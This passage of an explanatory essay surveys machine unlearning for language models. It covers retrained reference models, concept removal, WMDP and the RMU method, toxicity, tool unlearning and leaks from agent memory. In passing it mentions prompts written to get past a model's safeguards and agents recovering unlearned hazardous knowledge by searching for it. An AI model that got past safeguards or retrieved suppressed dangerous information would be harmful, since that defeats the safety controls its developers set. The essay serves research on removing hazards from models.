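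A method can be much more useful than the retrained reference for S, A(D \ S). It would have missed its target by almost 28 points if it were judged as untraining. This is strong evidence that A(D \ S) is the wrong standard for someone who wants to remove all of the corruption.

These experiments are weaker evidence that the target has to be a concept. The experimenters corrupted the pictures themselves, so they knew all of S_full and withheld part of it from the methods. Yoon and colleagues could describe the same task as deleting a definite set of records, most of which the developer has not yet found. *Delta-Influence* (2024) takes this approach. It starts from as little as one test example that the poison affects, traces the model's behavior back to the training examples responsible, and retrains without them. Triantafillou and colleagues list as an open question when a developer should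 search for more of S_full and when to rely on a method that generalizes. The experiments also used image models, and a subject in a language model's training data has much less clear boundaries than a white patch.

### How far a concept extends

A few examples usually fit more than one concept. The ten documents that contain the lighthouse novel are also examples of its author's work, of murder mysteries and of English prose. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a forget set smaller than S_full does not uniquely specify the concept. The person making the request therefore has to describe the target as well as give examples of it, and someone has to decide what the description covers.

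This is difficult even for a single fact. If a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, it should presumably also fail to answer when asked which city is the French seat of government. But it may still know that the French president's official residence is the Élysée Palace, that the palace is in Paris, and that presidents usually live in the capital, and it can work out the answer from these facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav et al., 2024) uses the term *deep unlearning* for removing a fact and also preventing the model from deducing it from what it retains.

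That demand is sensible if the fact is a secret, but a developer can usually block a deduction in several ways. Here she could remove the location of the palace, the president's address, or the general rule about presidents, and she cannot tell from the request which to choose.

Facts that follow from the target raise a similar problem. If the target is that Paris is the capital of France, one such fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. A model that retains this fact, along with the fact that the tower is in Paris, can recover the target. But removing everything that follows from the target would go too far, because it also follows that France has a capital.

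S_full gives an answer here, but it may not be the one the requester wanted. The reference model trains without any text that states the target fact. If it can still deduce the fact from the remaining texts, a correctly unlearned model may do so too. Removing a concept is then as permissive about deduction as deleting listed examples. A developer could achieve deep unlearning by also counting texts about the palace as examples of the concept, but this would define the concept as whatever must be removed to prevent the model from deducing the fact.

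Current methods can also remove too much. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that a model can make "Paris" a less likely answer by losing the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or even the tendency to give an answer after the word "is". In its experiment, unlearning the French capital also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. This figure compares the directions of parameter updates, not how often the model got Madrid wrong. Under the concept view, a method has to generalize from one sentence about Paris to its paraphrases without generalizing to Madrid.

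Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, try to state the intended scope formally. Their *real* forget set contains the matching texts in the training data. Their *ideal* forget set adds equivalent texts that are not there:

ideal set = real set ∪ {x′ not in D : x′ ~ x for some x in the real set}

The symbol ~ means that two texts carry the same information, for example because one paraphrases or logically entails the other. The relation applies both to whole domains, such as everything about Harry Potter, and to single statements, such as "Ron is 16 years old."

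Nobody can collect the ideal forget set, so the model that is to be unlearned writes an approximation of it. For a domain, the model lists characters and ideas, then writes texts about them. Further prompts are meant to get past its safeguards, and the procedure also keeps question-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, since it may have memorized them. For a single statement, the model writes rewordings. The procedure stops when new texts add little variety. A forget set made this way should match the model's knowledge more closely than one written by another model.

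The definition works well for paraphrases, but a sentence can entail another that doesn't carry the same information. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" entails "France has a capital". If the ideal set includes every entailed sentence, it includes things that nobody wants forgotten.

The ideal set also doesn't change the retrained reference, because its additional texts are not in the training data to begin with. Xu and colleagues accept that retraining without the real set remains the most feasible standard. Their set can provide better unlearning material and test questions, but it can't be used to determine which of those questions a correctly unlearned model should still be able to answer.

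RWKU, a benchmark for "real-world knowledge unlearning", does not use a retrained reference model. Each target is a model's knowledge of a real, famous person. A method receives the person's name and the original model, but no documents to forget and no data to retain. This is much closer to an actual request than TOFU is, because nobody has a list of all the training text about a famous person. Evaluators can ask about the person in many ways and check that the model retains its knowledge of related subjects.

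The evaluator has no equivalent of the 2% in the novel example. The right score isn't necessarily zero, since a model that had never read about a Brazilian footballer might still guess that he speaks Portuguese. The evaluator also can't tell from the answers alone how the model came to give them. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) uses RWKU to test a method in which the user marks a word in the prompt and the model responds as if it had forgotten that word. The paper's subtitle describes this as pretending to forget.

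### Patterns learned across many sources

Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make the more basic objection that removal works on separate pieces of data and cannot target a pattern that a model has learned from many of them. Triantafillou is also a coauthor of this paper. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since this objection is about what developers can remove, while the earlier position is about what a successful removal would look like.

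Cooper and colleagues distinguish what a model observes in training from what it can derive. A sentence that contains Susan's phone number is *observed information*, and a developer can find and delete it. Now suppose one document mentions that Carlos will be at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can derive that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which is *latent information* because no document states it. Cooper and colleagues call more complex combinations, such as Spiderman, Cubism or mathematical reasoning, *higher-order concepts*, and admit that the boundary between these and simpler latent information is somewhat arbitrary.

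A developer who tries to remove Spiderman by deleting data can easily delete too little or too much. Deleting the copyrighted pictures might leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes. Cooper and colleagues also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse. The pictures included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but some were people's own photographs with Mickey in them, and the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey.

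S_full handles the Mickey example well. CommonCanvas resembles a model retrained without S, the unlicensed pictures. The personal photographs also show Mickey, so they belong to S_full, and the reference model for concept removal would be trained without them. If that model could still draw something like Mickey by combining other cartoon mice, an unlearned model would be allowed to as well. The definition provides a standard even though Mickey is a pattern spread over many pictures, as long as people can agree on which pictures show him.

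They won't agree on every picture, but that may not matter much. In the novel example, suppose two developers disagree about whether a few essays on lighthouses in fiction belong to S_full. If their reference models answer 2% and 3% of the questions about the book, the disagreement is harmless, but if the models answer 2% and 40%, the request is too vague for either number to serve as the standard. With small models, researchers could test this by retraining once with the essays in S_full and once without them.

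The answer fails for Carlos because no document states that he will be in Philadelphia. If S_full contains only statements of that fact, it is empty, so the reference is the original model and there is nothing to unlearn, even though a stranger could use the model to find out where Carlos will be. A developer could instead put the two source documents into S_full, but one of them is only about where Susan lives, and she may not object to the model containing that information.

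It also fails for general skills. Triantafillou and colleagues say that their definition applies only where removing a well-defined subset of the data gives a meaningful reference. They say that edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of objects in a picture, may have no such subset because a model can learn it from many different examples. They exclude such capabilities from their definition and so partly accept the objection.

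They mention a related proposal, *distributional unlearning*, that defines the target without listing its members. It starts from two probability distributions, one for the material to remove and one for the material to keep, and aims to construct training data far from the first and close to the second. This allows for partial membership, but someone must still describe both distributions, and for edge detection the two would overlap almost completely.

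S_full therefore suits subjects that documents are *about*, such as a novel, a person or a cartoon mouse, but not abilities that a model can learn from documents about other things, such as writing a murder mystery set in a lighthouse.

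## Capabilities and behaviors as the target

Some researchers take the target of unlearning to be something a model can do or tends to do, whatever data it came from, because a dangerous capability can remain even after the data that seemed to teach it is completely removed. Suppose a developer finds that a model can help someone make a weapon, deletes every paper that seems to have taught it how, and retrains it without them. The new model can still give the same help if it learned enough from other texts.

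Liu and colleagues define unlearning as efficiently eliminating the influence of specific "unlearning targets" and removing "associated model capabilities", while preserving the model's performance on everything else. They say that removing the influence of data is often crucial for protecting intellectual property, and that removing capabilities is more practical for safety.

They describe the two goals as intertwined, but a method can achieve one without the other. In the weapon example, deletion removed the papers' influence but left the skill. A model can also lose a skill while its parameters retain traces of every paper that taught it. A safety team would care mainly about whether the model still has the skill.

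### Unlearning scope

Without a list of documents, a developer needs another way to specify what the model should unlearn. Liu and colleagues use the *unlearning scope*, an idea from research on editing single facts in trained models. In-scope examples are prompts on which the model's behavior should change, and out-of-scope examples are prompts on which it should stay the same. If the target is toxic text, prompts likely to elicit it are in scope, and general-knowledge questions and harmless conversation are out of scope.

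The difficult prompts are close to the boundary of the target. A method may work on the original question but fail on a rewording, a translation, or a question that takes several steps of reasoning. It may also damage the model's knowledge of a neighboring subject, such as econometrics when the target is economics. Liu and colleagues concede that the exact scope of a target can be hard to determine.

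In the lighthouse example, the author might want the model to lose the ability to write a murder mystery set in a lighthouse. The scope could include every request for such a story and exclude requests to summarize existing novels. This target would not require tracing the ability to particular documents, but someone would have to decide whether a murder mystery set on an oil rig is in scope.

Liu and colleagues give a common way of turning a scope into a training objective:

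minimize over θ: E_F[ℓ(y_f | x; θ)] + λ × E_R[ℓ(y | x; θ)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, and ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a given reply to the prompt x. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The reply y_f is what the developer wants the model to give after unlearning, and y is the ordinary reply it should keep giving. The first term has the same form whether or not the model trained on the forget set.

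The developer has to choose y_f, which could be "I don't know" or an invented replacement. Eldan and Russinovich, for example, replaced the Harry Potter sport "Quidditch" with "Skyball". Liu and colleagues worry that such replacements blur the line between unlearning and hallucination. Methods such as gradient ascent avoid the choice by moving the model away from its old reply without specifying a new one.

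### Hazardous knowledge and RMU

The main test of this approach is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four answer options. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions test closely related knowledge instead. Li, Pan and colleagues distinguish three levels: ordinary science, such as what mitochondria do; expert knowledge close to a hazard, such as advanced virology; and the hazard itself, such as instructions for a bioweapon. Their questions come from the expert level. Specialists worked out what an attacker would need to know at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about the precursors and components of that knowledge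 and about closely related knowledge. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive ones and had the rest assessed under US export rules.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). As a language model processes text, each of its layers converts every token into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, which it passes to the next layer. RMU changes these activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on other text:

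forget loss = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

M_old(t) and M_new(t) are the activations for token t at one chosen layer in the original model and in the model being modified. The vector u is a fixed random unit vector, c is a scale, and α weights the retain loss. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance.

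For instance, suppose each activation had only two numbers, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 10. The method would pull every activation on hazardous text toward (6, 8). A token with the activation (1, 2) would start with a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61, which training would reduce by moving the activation. On ordinary text, any move away from (1, 2) would add to the retain loss. Li, Pan and colleagues found that larger activations in an early layer seem to be hard for later layers to process. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

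The forget sets were biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain set was Wikipedia articles. The method never trained on the benchmark's questions, so a lower score would show that its effect extended beyond the training examples.

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, answered 63.7% of the biology questions and 44.0% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU reduced these scores to 31.2% and 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three older methods did much worse. The one that reduced the biology score most, to 43.8%, also reduced the model's conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU left it at 7.10.

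RMU was less precise than the overall exam score suggests. It preserved scores in college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced those in virology and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues describe these reductions as unlearning too much.

### Results since 2024

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers Zephyr-7B's activations away from the targeted material while the model is running, without changing any parameters. The model's cybersecurity score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, and its general score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%.

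UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), inserts small components called adapters into a model's middle layers and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It first finds a change in activations that would make the model more confident in its original answer. The adapter then pushes activations toward the opposite point, but only along directions that the retained text hardly uses. The table compares UUE with RMU on Yi-34B, a larger model that both teams used.

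| Yi-34B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| RMU, as Li, Pan and colleagues reported in 2024 | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| RMU, as Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 | 51.2% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| UUE, 2026 | 45.2% | 27.4% | 71.0% |

UUE beats the RMU results that Wang and colleagues report, but in biology it does much worse than the 2024 result. On this model, two and a half years of work have slightly improved the figures for cybersecurity and general knowledge, but not for biology.

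Wang and colleagues also show that a method can do well on WMDP by damaging the model. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent reduced the average WMDP score to 24.5%, which is about chance, but it also reduced the score in MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity from 60.8% to 24.3%. They conclude that a low WMDP score alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

Nor is 25% always the right score to aim for. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, of which 20 turned out to test nothing dangerous. One asked which command changes the permissions of a file. A model that started at 58% should keep answering those 20 at its old rate and guess the other 108, which gives

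(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at about 44%, gives 28%. If the sample is representative, RMU had already reached the right cybersecurity score in 2024, and a lower score would mean the model had also lost some harmless knowledge.

### Knowledge, capability and danger

A lower WMDP score could mean that a model contains less knowledge, can do less, or is less dangerous. These are different claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

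Li, Pan and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from the model's activations. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. After RMU, the probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This is better evidence than the answers alone, since a model might retain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Still, other researchers have sometimes recovered knowledge that unlearning appeared to have removed. The activation-redirection result is even weaker evidence of lost knowledge, because the parameters that produced the original answers are unchanged.

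Another problem with the multiple-choice format is that a model that knew no biology could still score far above the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The score after RMU is only 31.2%, which suggests that the method also disrupts the model's ability to guess well on biology questions. This would make sense, because RMU distorts the processing of the whole question, including the clues in the answer options.

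To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question whose answer three other language models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) bases its results on multiple-choice questions and likewise cautions that open-ended formats need further validation.

Their main experiment helps to separate knowledge from capability. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without documents related to hazardous biology. They compared these with models trained on the unfiltered data and then modified by *circuit breaking*, which, like RMU, changes activations on harmful text and preserves them on other text.

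The filtered models scored at chance when they had to rate each answer separately, so they seem to have lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 new questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use the abstracts, but the models with circuit breaking did poorly.

So filtering removed knowledge but left the model able to use it when supplied from outside, while circuit breaking impaired that ability as well. A developer who fears that users will paste in dangerous papers, or connect the model to a search engine, needs circuit breaking or something like it. A developer who wants approved researchers to use the model might prefer filtering, and could give them access to a separate database of sensitive material.

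Danger is the hardest of the three to measure. Li, Pan and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed for a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on abilities WMDP does not test, such as interpreting images and operating tools. Danger also depends on what users could find without the model, and a model that only repeats what it finds with a search tool may add little to that.

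Li, Pan and colleagues have some evidence linking the benchmark to more dangerous material. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This supports using the public questions as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge. It doesn't show how much harder an attack would become, because the private questions also test knowledge, in the same format.

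### Toxicity, bias and hallucination

Researchers also use unlearning to change how a model tends to respond, for example to make it rarely write insults. A model that writes insults can usually explain what an insult is, and most people would want it to keep that knowledge.

Liu and colleagues list several ways to target toxicity. One is to collect harmful prompts and replies and use them as the forget set. Another is to train the model with a reward for less toxic text, so a scoring rule defines the target. A third is to fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text, measure how its parameters change, and subtract that change from the original. Evaluators then give the modified model prompts that tend to elicit toxic replies and check its performance on unrelated prompts.

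Liu and colleagues argue that unlearning can be cheaper than the usual training on human preferences. Developers can collect examples of bad responses from user complaints or from testers who try to elicit them, but they often have to pay people to write good ones.

A scoring rule makes the target measurable, but the result depends on the cutoff. Suppose a classifier rates each of a model's 1,000 replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, 80 replies score above 0.8 and 200 score above 0.5. Afterwards, 10 score above 0.8 and 120 score above 0.5. A developer who counts replies above 0.8 as toxic can report a reduction of nearly 90%, while one who uses 0.5 can report 40%.

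Unlearning bias also requires deciding what an unbiased model would do. Liu and colleagues describe an attempt to unlearn associations between gender and professions by training a model toward "de-biased" responses. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, an unbiased model might refer to an unspecified nurse as "she" half the time, nine times in ten, or never, using "they" instead. Each answer implies a different test, and a model that passes one can fail the others. Liu and colleagues record no test in this study of whether the model stayed useful for other purposes.

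Hallucination has a clearer standard, because a statement is often either true or false. But the target could be a particular false answer or the general tendency to make things up. Liu and colleagues report that unlearning can reduce hallucination when a developer supplies specific questions and the wrong answers to avoid. They also suggest removing false documents that cause common misconceptions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, however, attributes hallucinations to tangled associations in the parameters, with no specific training example to remove, and concludes that unlearning methods are not well suited to the problem.

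Both positions are reasonable for the cases they cover. A developer can make a model stop giving a wrong date for a battle, and if the model learned that date from one bad website, deleting that website's data might also work. Neither step would stop the model from inventing a date for another battle. Unlearning the wrong date also doesn't teach the model the right one, so it may give another wrong date instead.

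### Where harm begins

All of these targets depend on a decision about what is harmful. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone asks a model how to get revenge on a friend. Before unlearning, the model suggested revealing her secrets or making her look bad in front of others. Afterwards, it declined to help, because the method trained it to prefer refusals (whether that counts as unlearning is disputed). Many people would prefer the refusal, but a novelist writing about feuding teenagers might have found the first answer useful and quite mild.

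Even biology experts disagree about the boundary, or at least draw it differently for different purposes. Li, Pan and colleagues treat the loss of introductory virology as damage. O'Brien and colleagues use some biology questions from the same exam to check that a model keeps harmless knowledge, but they leave out virology because it overlaps too much with what WMDP tests. A drop in virology scores would therefore count against a method in the first study but not the second.

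Li, Pan and colleagues also weighed safety against usefulness when choosing what to unlearn. They mostly left defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, out of the benchmark because losing it would make a model less useful to well-meaning users. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. The same knowledge would then be a target for some users but not others, so the target depends on a policy about use.

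Yoon and colleagues object to calling this unlearning because two careful engineers could draw the line in different places. Defenders can accept this point and reply that safety rules always involve such decisions. Export controls also require someone to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and governments keep them even though the boundary is debatable.

The decision also need not make the result vague. Xu and colleagues propose that a method should pass only if it meets three limits fixed in advance:

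V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η, D ≤ κ

Here V measures how much of the target remains, Q measures how useful the model still is, and D measures how much the model changed outside the target. The conditions must hold for every route, form of access and point in time that the evaluation covers. Engineers who disagree about where to set the limits can still agree on whether a method met them. WMDP could supply V for hazardous biology, and virology questions could count toward V, D or neither. The formula doesn't ensure that the tests are good, so a developer who chooses easy ones will pass.

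### Skills with no dataset of their own

The most basic objection to unlearning a general skill is that no set of documents corresponds to it. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such skills from concept removal for this reason. For instance, a model could learn careful planning from almost any text in which people pursue goals, and that skill could help someone attack a power station or organize a wedding.

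O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows that the objection is weaker for specialized factual knowledge. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from hazardous biology papers. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, including much harmless text, because they preferred removing too much to missing something hazardous. The resulting models lacked the targeted knowledge, without a noticeable loss of general ability. They are in effect retrained references for a hazardous subject, at least for models of this size. A similar filter for planning, by contrast, would have to remove most of the corpus.

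For general skills, the defenders have no retrained model to use as a reference. They can say they don't need one, because their standard is what the model does on prompts within the scope. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal as a model that cannot show the unwanted behavior after unlearning, even in a foreign language, under attempts to extract the knowledge, or after a little further training. This ideal does not depend on which documents the model was trained on.

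This answers the complaint that the target has no dataset, but not the complaint that dangerous and useful abilities overlap. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so changes aimed at one also affect the other. Li, Pan and colleagues encountered this overlap when choosing their retain set. They had collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts for it, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles on other subjects, because training on closely related texts risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget. Using only distant subjects left virology and computer security unprotected.

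Later methods have not solved the problem. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the low-rank version of UUE preserved more related knowledge in Zephyr-7B than RMU did, but accuracy in related subjects still fell from 60.8% to 49.3%. In cybersecurity the conflict may be unavoidable, since defending a network requires understanding the attacks on it. Cooper and colleagues criticize proponents who assume that a dual-use subject such as synthetic biology can be singled out for removal. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) concludes that unlearning can't be a comprehensive solution for such subjects, partly because of its side effects.

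A strict data definition would not remove this overlap. Deleting virology papers also removes useful virology knowledge from a model, and deleting too few leaves the danger in place. Defenders argue that safety depends on the outcome, and the experiment with the abstracts supports them here. The filtered models had the training history that a data definition requires, since the developers had removed the hazardous documents before training, yet they could answer the dangerous questions as soon as someone supplied a relevant text. Circuit breaking prevented this without removing anything from the training data, and models that combined it with filtering performed best across O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

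## Stating the target in each request

A single request to forget something may require several kinds of change. Suppose the developer from the lighthouse example runs a chatbot that can search a library containing the novel and saves notes on what each user has been reading. To satisfy the author, the developer may have to change the model, delete the library's copy and clear some of the notes. If "unlearning" meant only one of these changes, the whole task would have no common name, and researchers working on one part could easily miss work on the others.

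In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues keep the broad term "unlearning" and expect each study to specify what it removes, where it removes it from, and what its tests support. They define machine unlearning as aiming to "remove target influence while preserving other capabilities", which does not mention training data. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, published in March 2026 by much the same team (Xu, Du and colleagues), described the aim as approximating the model that training without specified data would have produced. That definition works poorly for a note the chatbot saved last week, because the note was never training data and retraining wouldn't affect it.

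A paper that states its target is also clear whichever meaning of "unlearning" the field eventually adopts. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word for one task and Triantafillou and colleagues for another, so readers can't tell from the word alone which task a paper addresses.

### Five layers, two families and four sizes

Xu and colleagues compare studies by asking five questions, which they call layers, in a fixed order. They illustrate the layers with ToolDelete, a method for removing a model's ability to use particular tools.

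| Layer | Question | Answer for ToolDelete |
|---|---|---|
| Request semantics | What should go, and what should stay? | Skill with some tools should go; other tools and general abilities should stay |
| System scope | Which components does the study cover? | One model trained to use tools |
| Information locus | Where can the target reside or affect behavior? | The model's parameters |
| Intervention | What does the method change? | Those parameters |
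| Evidence-backed claim | What do the tests support? | The model uses the deleted tools less well |

The order matters because each answer limits the next. For example, a study that covers only a model can't support a claim about a whole chatbot, however good its scores are.

The first layer sorts targets into two families, *content and knowledge*, such as a passage of text or a person's address, and *behavior and capability*, such as a habit of writing insults or skill with a tool. Targets also come in four sizes: instance, entity, concept and domain. In the lighthouse example, these could be one chapter, the novel, the idea of a lighthouse murder mystery, and crime fiction. Family and size are separate choices, since someone could want a model to lose its knowledge of crime fiction or its ability to write it.

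These labels are too coarse to replace a description of the target. Xu and colleagues list the Harry Potter books as a copyright "domain", but a developer could reasonably call a single novel either an entity or a domain. The families also overlap, because answering a hard virology question takes both knowledge and skill.

### A skill with a tool

*Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) introduced tool unlearning, the task that ToolDelete addresses. Developers often teach a model to use outside programs by training it on pairs of queries and responses. They may later want the model to lose its skill with one program because that program has a security flaw, has gone out of service or conflicts with privacy rules. The training pairs are known, but Cheng and Amiri target the skill and distinguish removing it from forgetting individual samples.

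ToolDelete trains the model to respond to requests involving a deleted tool as a model without tool training would. It protects general knowledge with *task arithmetic*, which adds or subtracts differences between the parameters of related models. Xu and colleagues report that when ToolDelete removed 20% of the tools from ToolAlpaca 7B, a model trained on tool demonstrations, the score on tasks for those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7. The score for the remaining tools barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3, and general performance fell from 24.1 to 23.1.

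The drop is large and selective, but whether 28.7 is the right score depends on how well a model without tool training does on the same tasks.

Stating the target as a skill also separates it from two other targets that a developer might confuse with it: permission to use a tool and the effects of past use. If a developer blocks access to an email program, the model still knows how to use it and can do so again if someone restores access. If the model once emailed a customer's address to a supplier, making it forget how to send email does not remove that message from the supplier's inbox. ToolDelete's tests do not cover such past effects.

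### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Many chatbots search a store of documents and add the relevant ones to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Agents*, systems that plan and act over many steps, may also keep notes from earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues include both because either can bring back information after a developer has removed it from the model. They call it *split forgetting* when removal succeeds in one place but another still exposes the target. For example, an address may be copied from a customer record into a profile summary and then into a saved answer, so deleting the record leaves two copies.

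*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares tests of a model with tests of the agent built on it. Each experiment placed invented personal details in one location: the model's parameters, its prompt or its retrieval store. When the details were in the prompt or the store, the tests from TOFU and a similar benchmark found no leak, because they measure only what the model itself has learned. The agent revealed the details on 22–86% of queries. This count is strict because it includes details that appear only in the agent's reasoning or search results, which a product might hide from users. Still, changing the parameters could not have deleted a record in the store.

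A system can also keep answering questions about information that has been deleted from its memory. Xu and colleagues describe SBU, a prototype that removes medical information from both a model and its memory. After it deleted 100 items, searches of the memory found none of them, but the system still answered 73.0% of the questions about them correctly. Their absence from memory is therefore poor evidence about the model. The correct answers don't prove that the model update failed, though, because a medical model might have learned many of them from other sources.

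Even deleting a memory is harder than deleting a file, because agents write new memories from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and the memory system mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that researchers could recover information from summaries in about 20% of cases after deleting only the original record. Deleting or redacting the summaries as well reduced this to zero.

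Some systems can't carry out the request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested whether memory systems remove information when a user asks them to in ordinary language. One system, A-MEM, could overwrite a note but not delete it, so it handled nearly all requests to replace a fact, but most of the information users asked it to delete survived.

To cover such copies, Xu and colleagues define what a developer has to deal with as

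required state = target records ∪ material derived from them ∪ anything that could restore either

The last part includes backups. The formula defines the task, but the developer still has to find the copies, and can't claim to have a complete list of them without a record of which memories came from which.

An agent can also recover unlearned information by looking it up. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) calls this *tool-mediated recovery* and trains agents not to search for the forgotten answer. Whether recovery is a failure depends on the request, which is a good reason to state the target. A novelist who wanted her text out of the training data has no complaint if the chatbot finds a review of her book online, but a safety team that wanted to keep weapon instructions from users would consider it a serious failure if the chatbot found them.

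### Forgetting to improve a model

Xu and colleagues use the term *functional forgetting* for weakening or removing something to study or improve a model. For instance, a researcher might make a model unlearn one step of its written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the answer may have depended on that step. Another approach, graceful forgetting, periodically unlearns some responses during ordinary training to help the model learn. Researchers have also suggested using forgetting to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

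In the March version, functional forgetting was one of two main branches of the field, alongside "safety forgetting", which covered privacy, copyright and harmful content. By September, the team had organized the survey around removal. They gave functional forgetting a smaller part and insisted on separate evidence for its benefits.

Suppose a model's score in mathematics rises from 60% to 65% after it unlearns some old solutions. The extra training might have caused the improvement, so a researcher would need to compare the model with one trained on the same data, with the same computation, but without the unlearning. Guessing the cause is risky because Xu and colleagues cite work in which models improved at mathematics even when their training rewarded random or incorrect answers. The higher score is also no evidence that the solutions are gone, which could be tested only by trying to recover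 them.

A developer who dropped arithmetic from a model for efficiency, the motive that Lizzo and Heck suggest, would care about the savings and probably wouldn't mind if an expert could recover the arithmetic. Often nobody would need to test whether that was possible. Functional forgetting is therefore the weakest part of the case for using "unlearning" broadly. It uses the same methods as other unlearning, but it can succeed without removing the target's influence, and Xu and colleagues define unlearning as removing that influence.

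### The dispute over qualified terms

A possible compromise is to keep "unlearning" as the general word and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this reasonable if each term comes with an explicit guarantee and a baseline. They would reserve "data unlearning" for claims about matching a retrained model, and would ask researchers who aim to control outputs to name and test that goal separately. Adding "data" to a title would not by itself stop researchers from promising deletion and then counting a missing answer as success.

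Triantafillou and colleagues object that "data unlearning" could name either the procedure or its outcome. The same objection applies to "behavior unlearning". Suppose a developer uses 500 toxic replies as a forget set, and the model stops giving those replies but still insults people in other words. One researcher might call this behavior unlearning because the developer was trying to remove a behavior, while another might not because the behavior is still there.

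Yoon and colleagues' condition mostly answers the objection. If "behavior unlearning" means that at most 1% of replies to a set of new prompts are toxic, the term names an outcome and this model clearly fails. With Triantafillou and colleagues' reference models, their two terms also name outcomes. But people still seem likely to use the qualified terms without the conditions, given that several papers used TOFU without its retrained model.

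Triantafillou and colleagues also reject the view that a clear problem statement in each paper would be enough. They concede that it is hard to coordinate definitions across such a large literature, but expect shared definitions to help researchers exchange findings and choose suitable methods and metrics. This criticism is fair, since anyone looking for a method that generalizes from a few examples would have to read every problem statement. Xu and colleagues' layers reduce that work by applying the same questions to every study. The two proposals complement each other, because Triantafillou and colleagues also ask authors to state precisely which problem they are solving.

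### The novel as a full specification

Xu and colleagues formally define a request with seven entries: target, authority, granularity (the size of the target), regime (whether the request stands alone or belongs to a series), boundary, policy and horizon. They include no entry for a reference model, although they ask researchers to give one when reporting an evaluation. Without a reference model, two developers could fill in all seven entries identically and aim for very different scores. The specification below adds a reference, as Yoon and colleagues' condition requires, and lists separately what should stay.

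| Entry | Request about the lighthouse novel |
|---|---|
| Target | The novel's text and knowledge of its plot and characters |
| To be kept | Other murder mysteries, facts about lighthouses, and the ability to write fiction |
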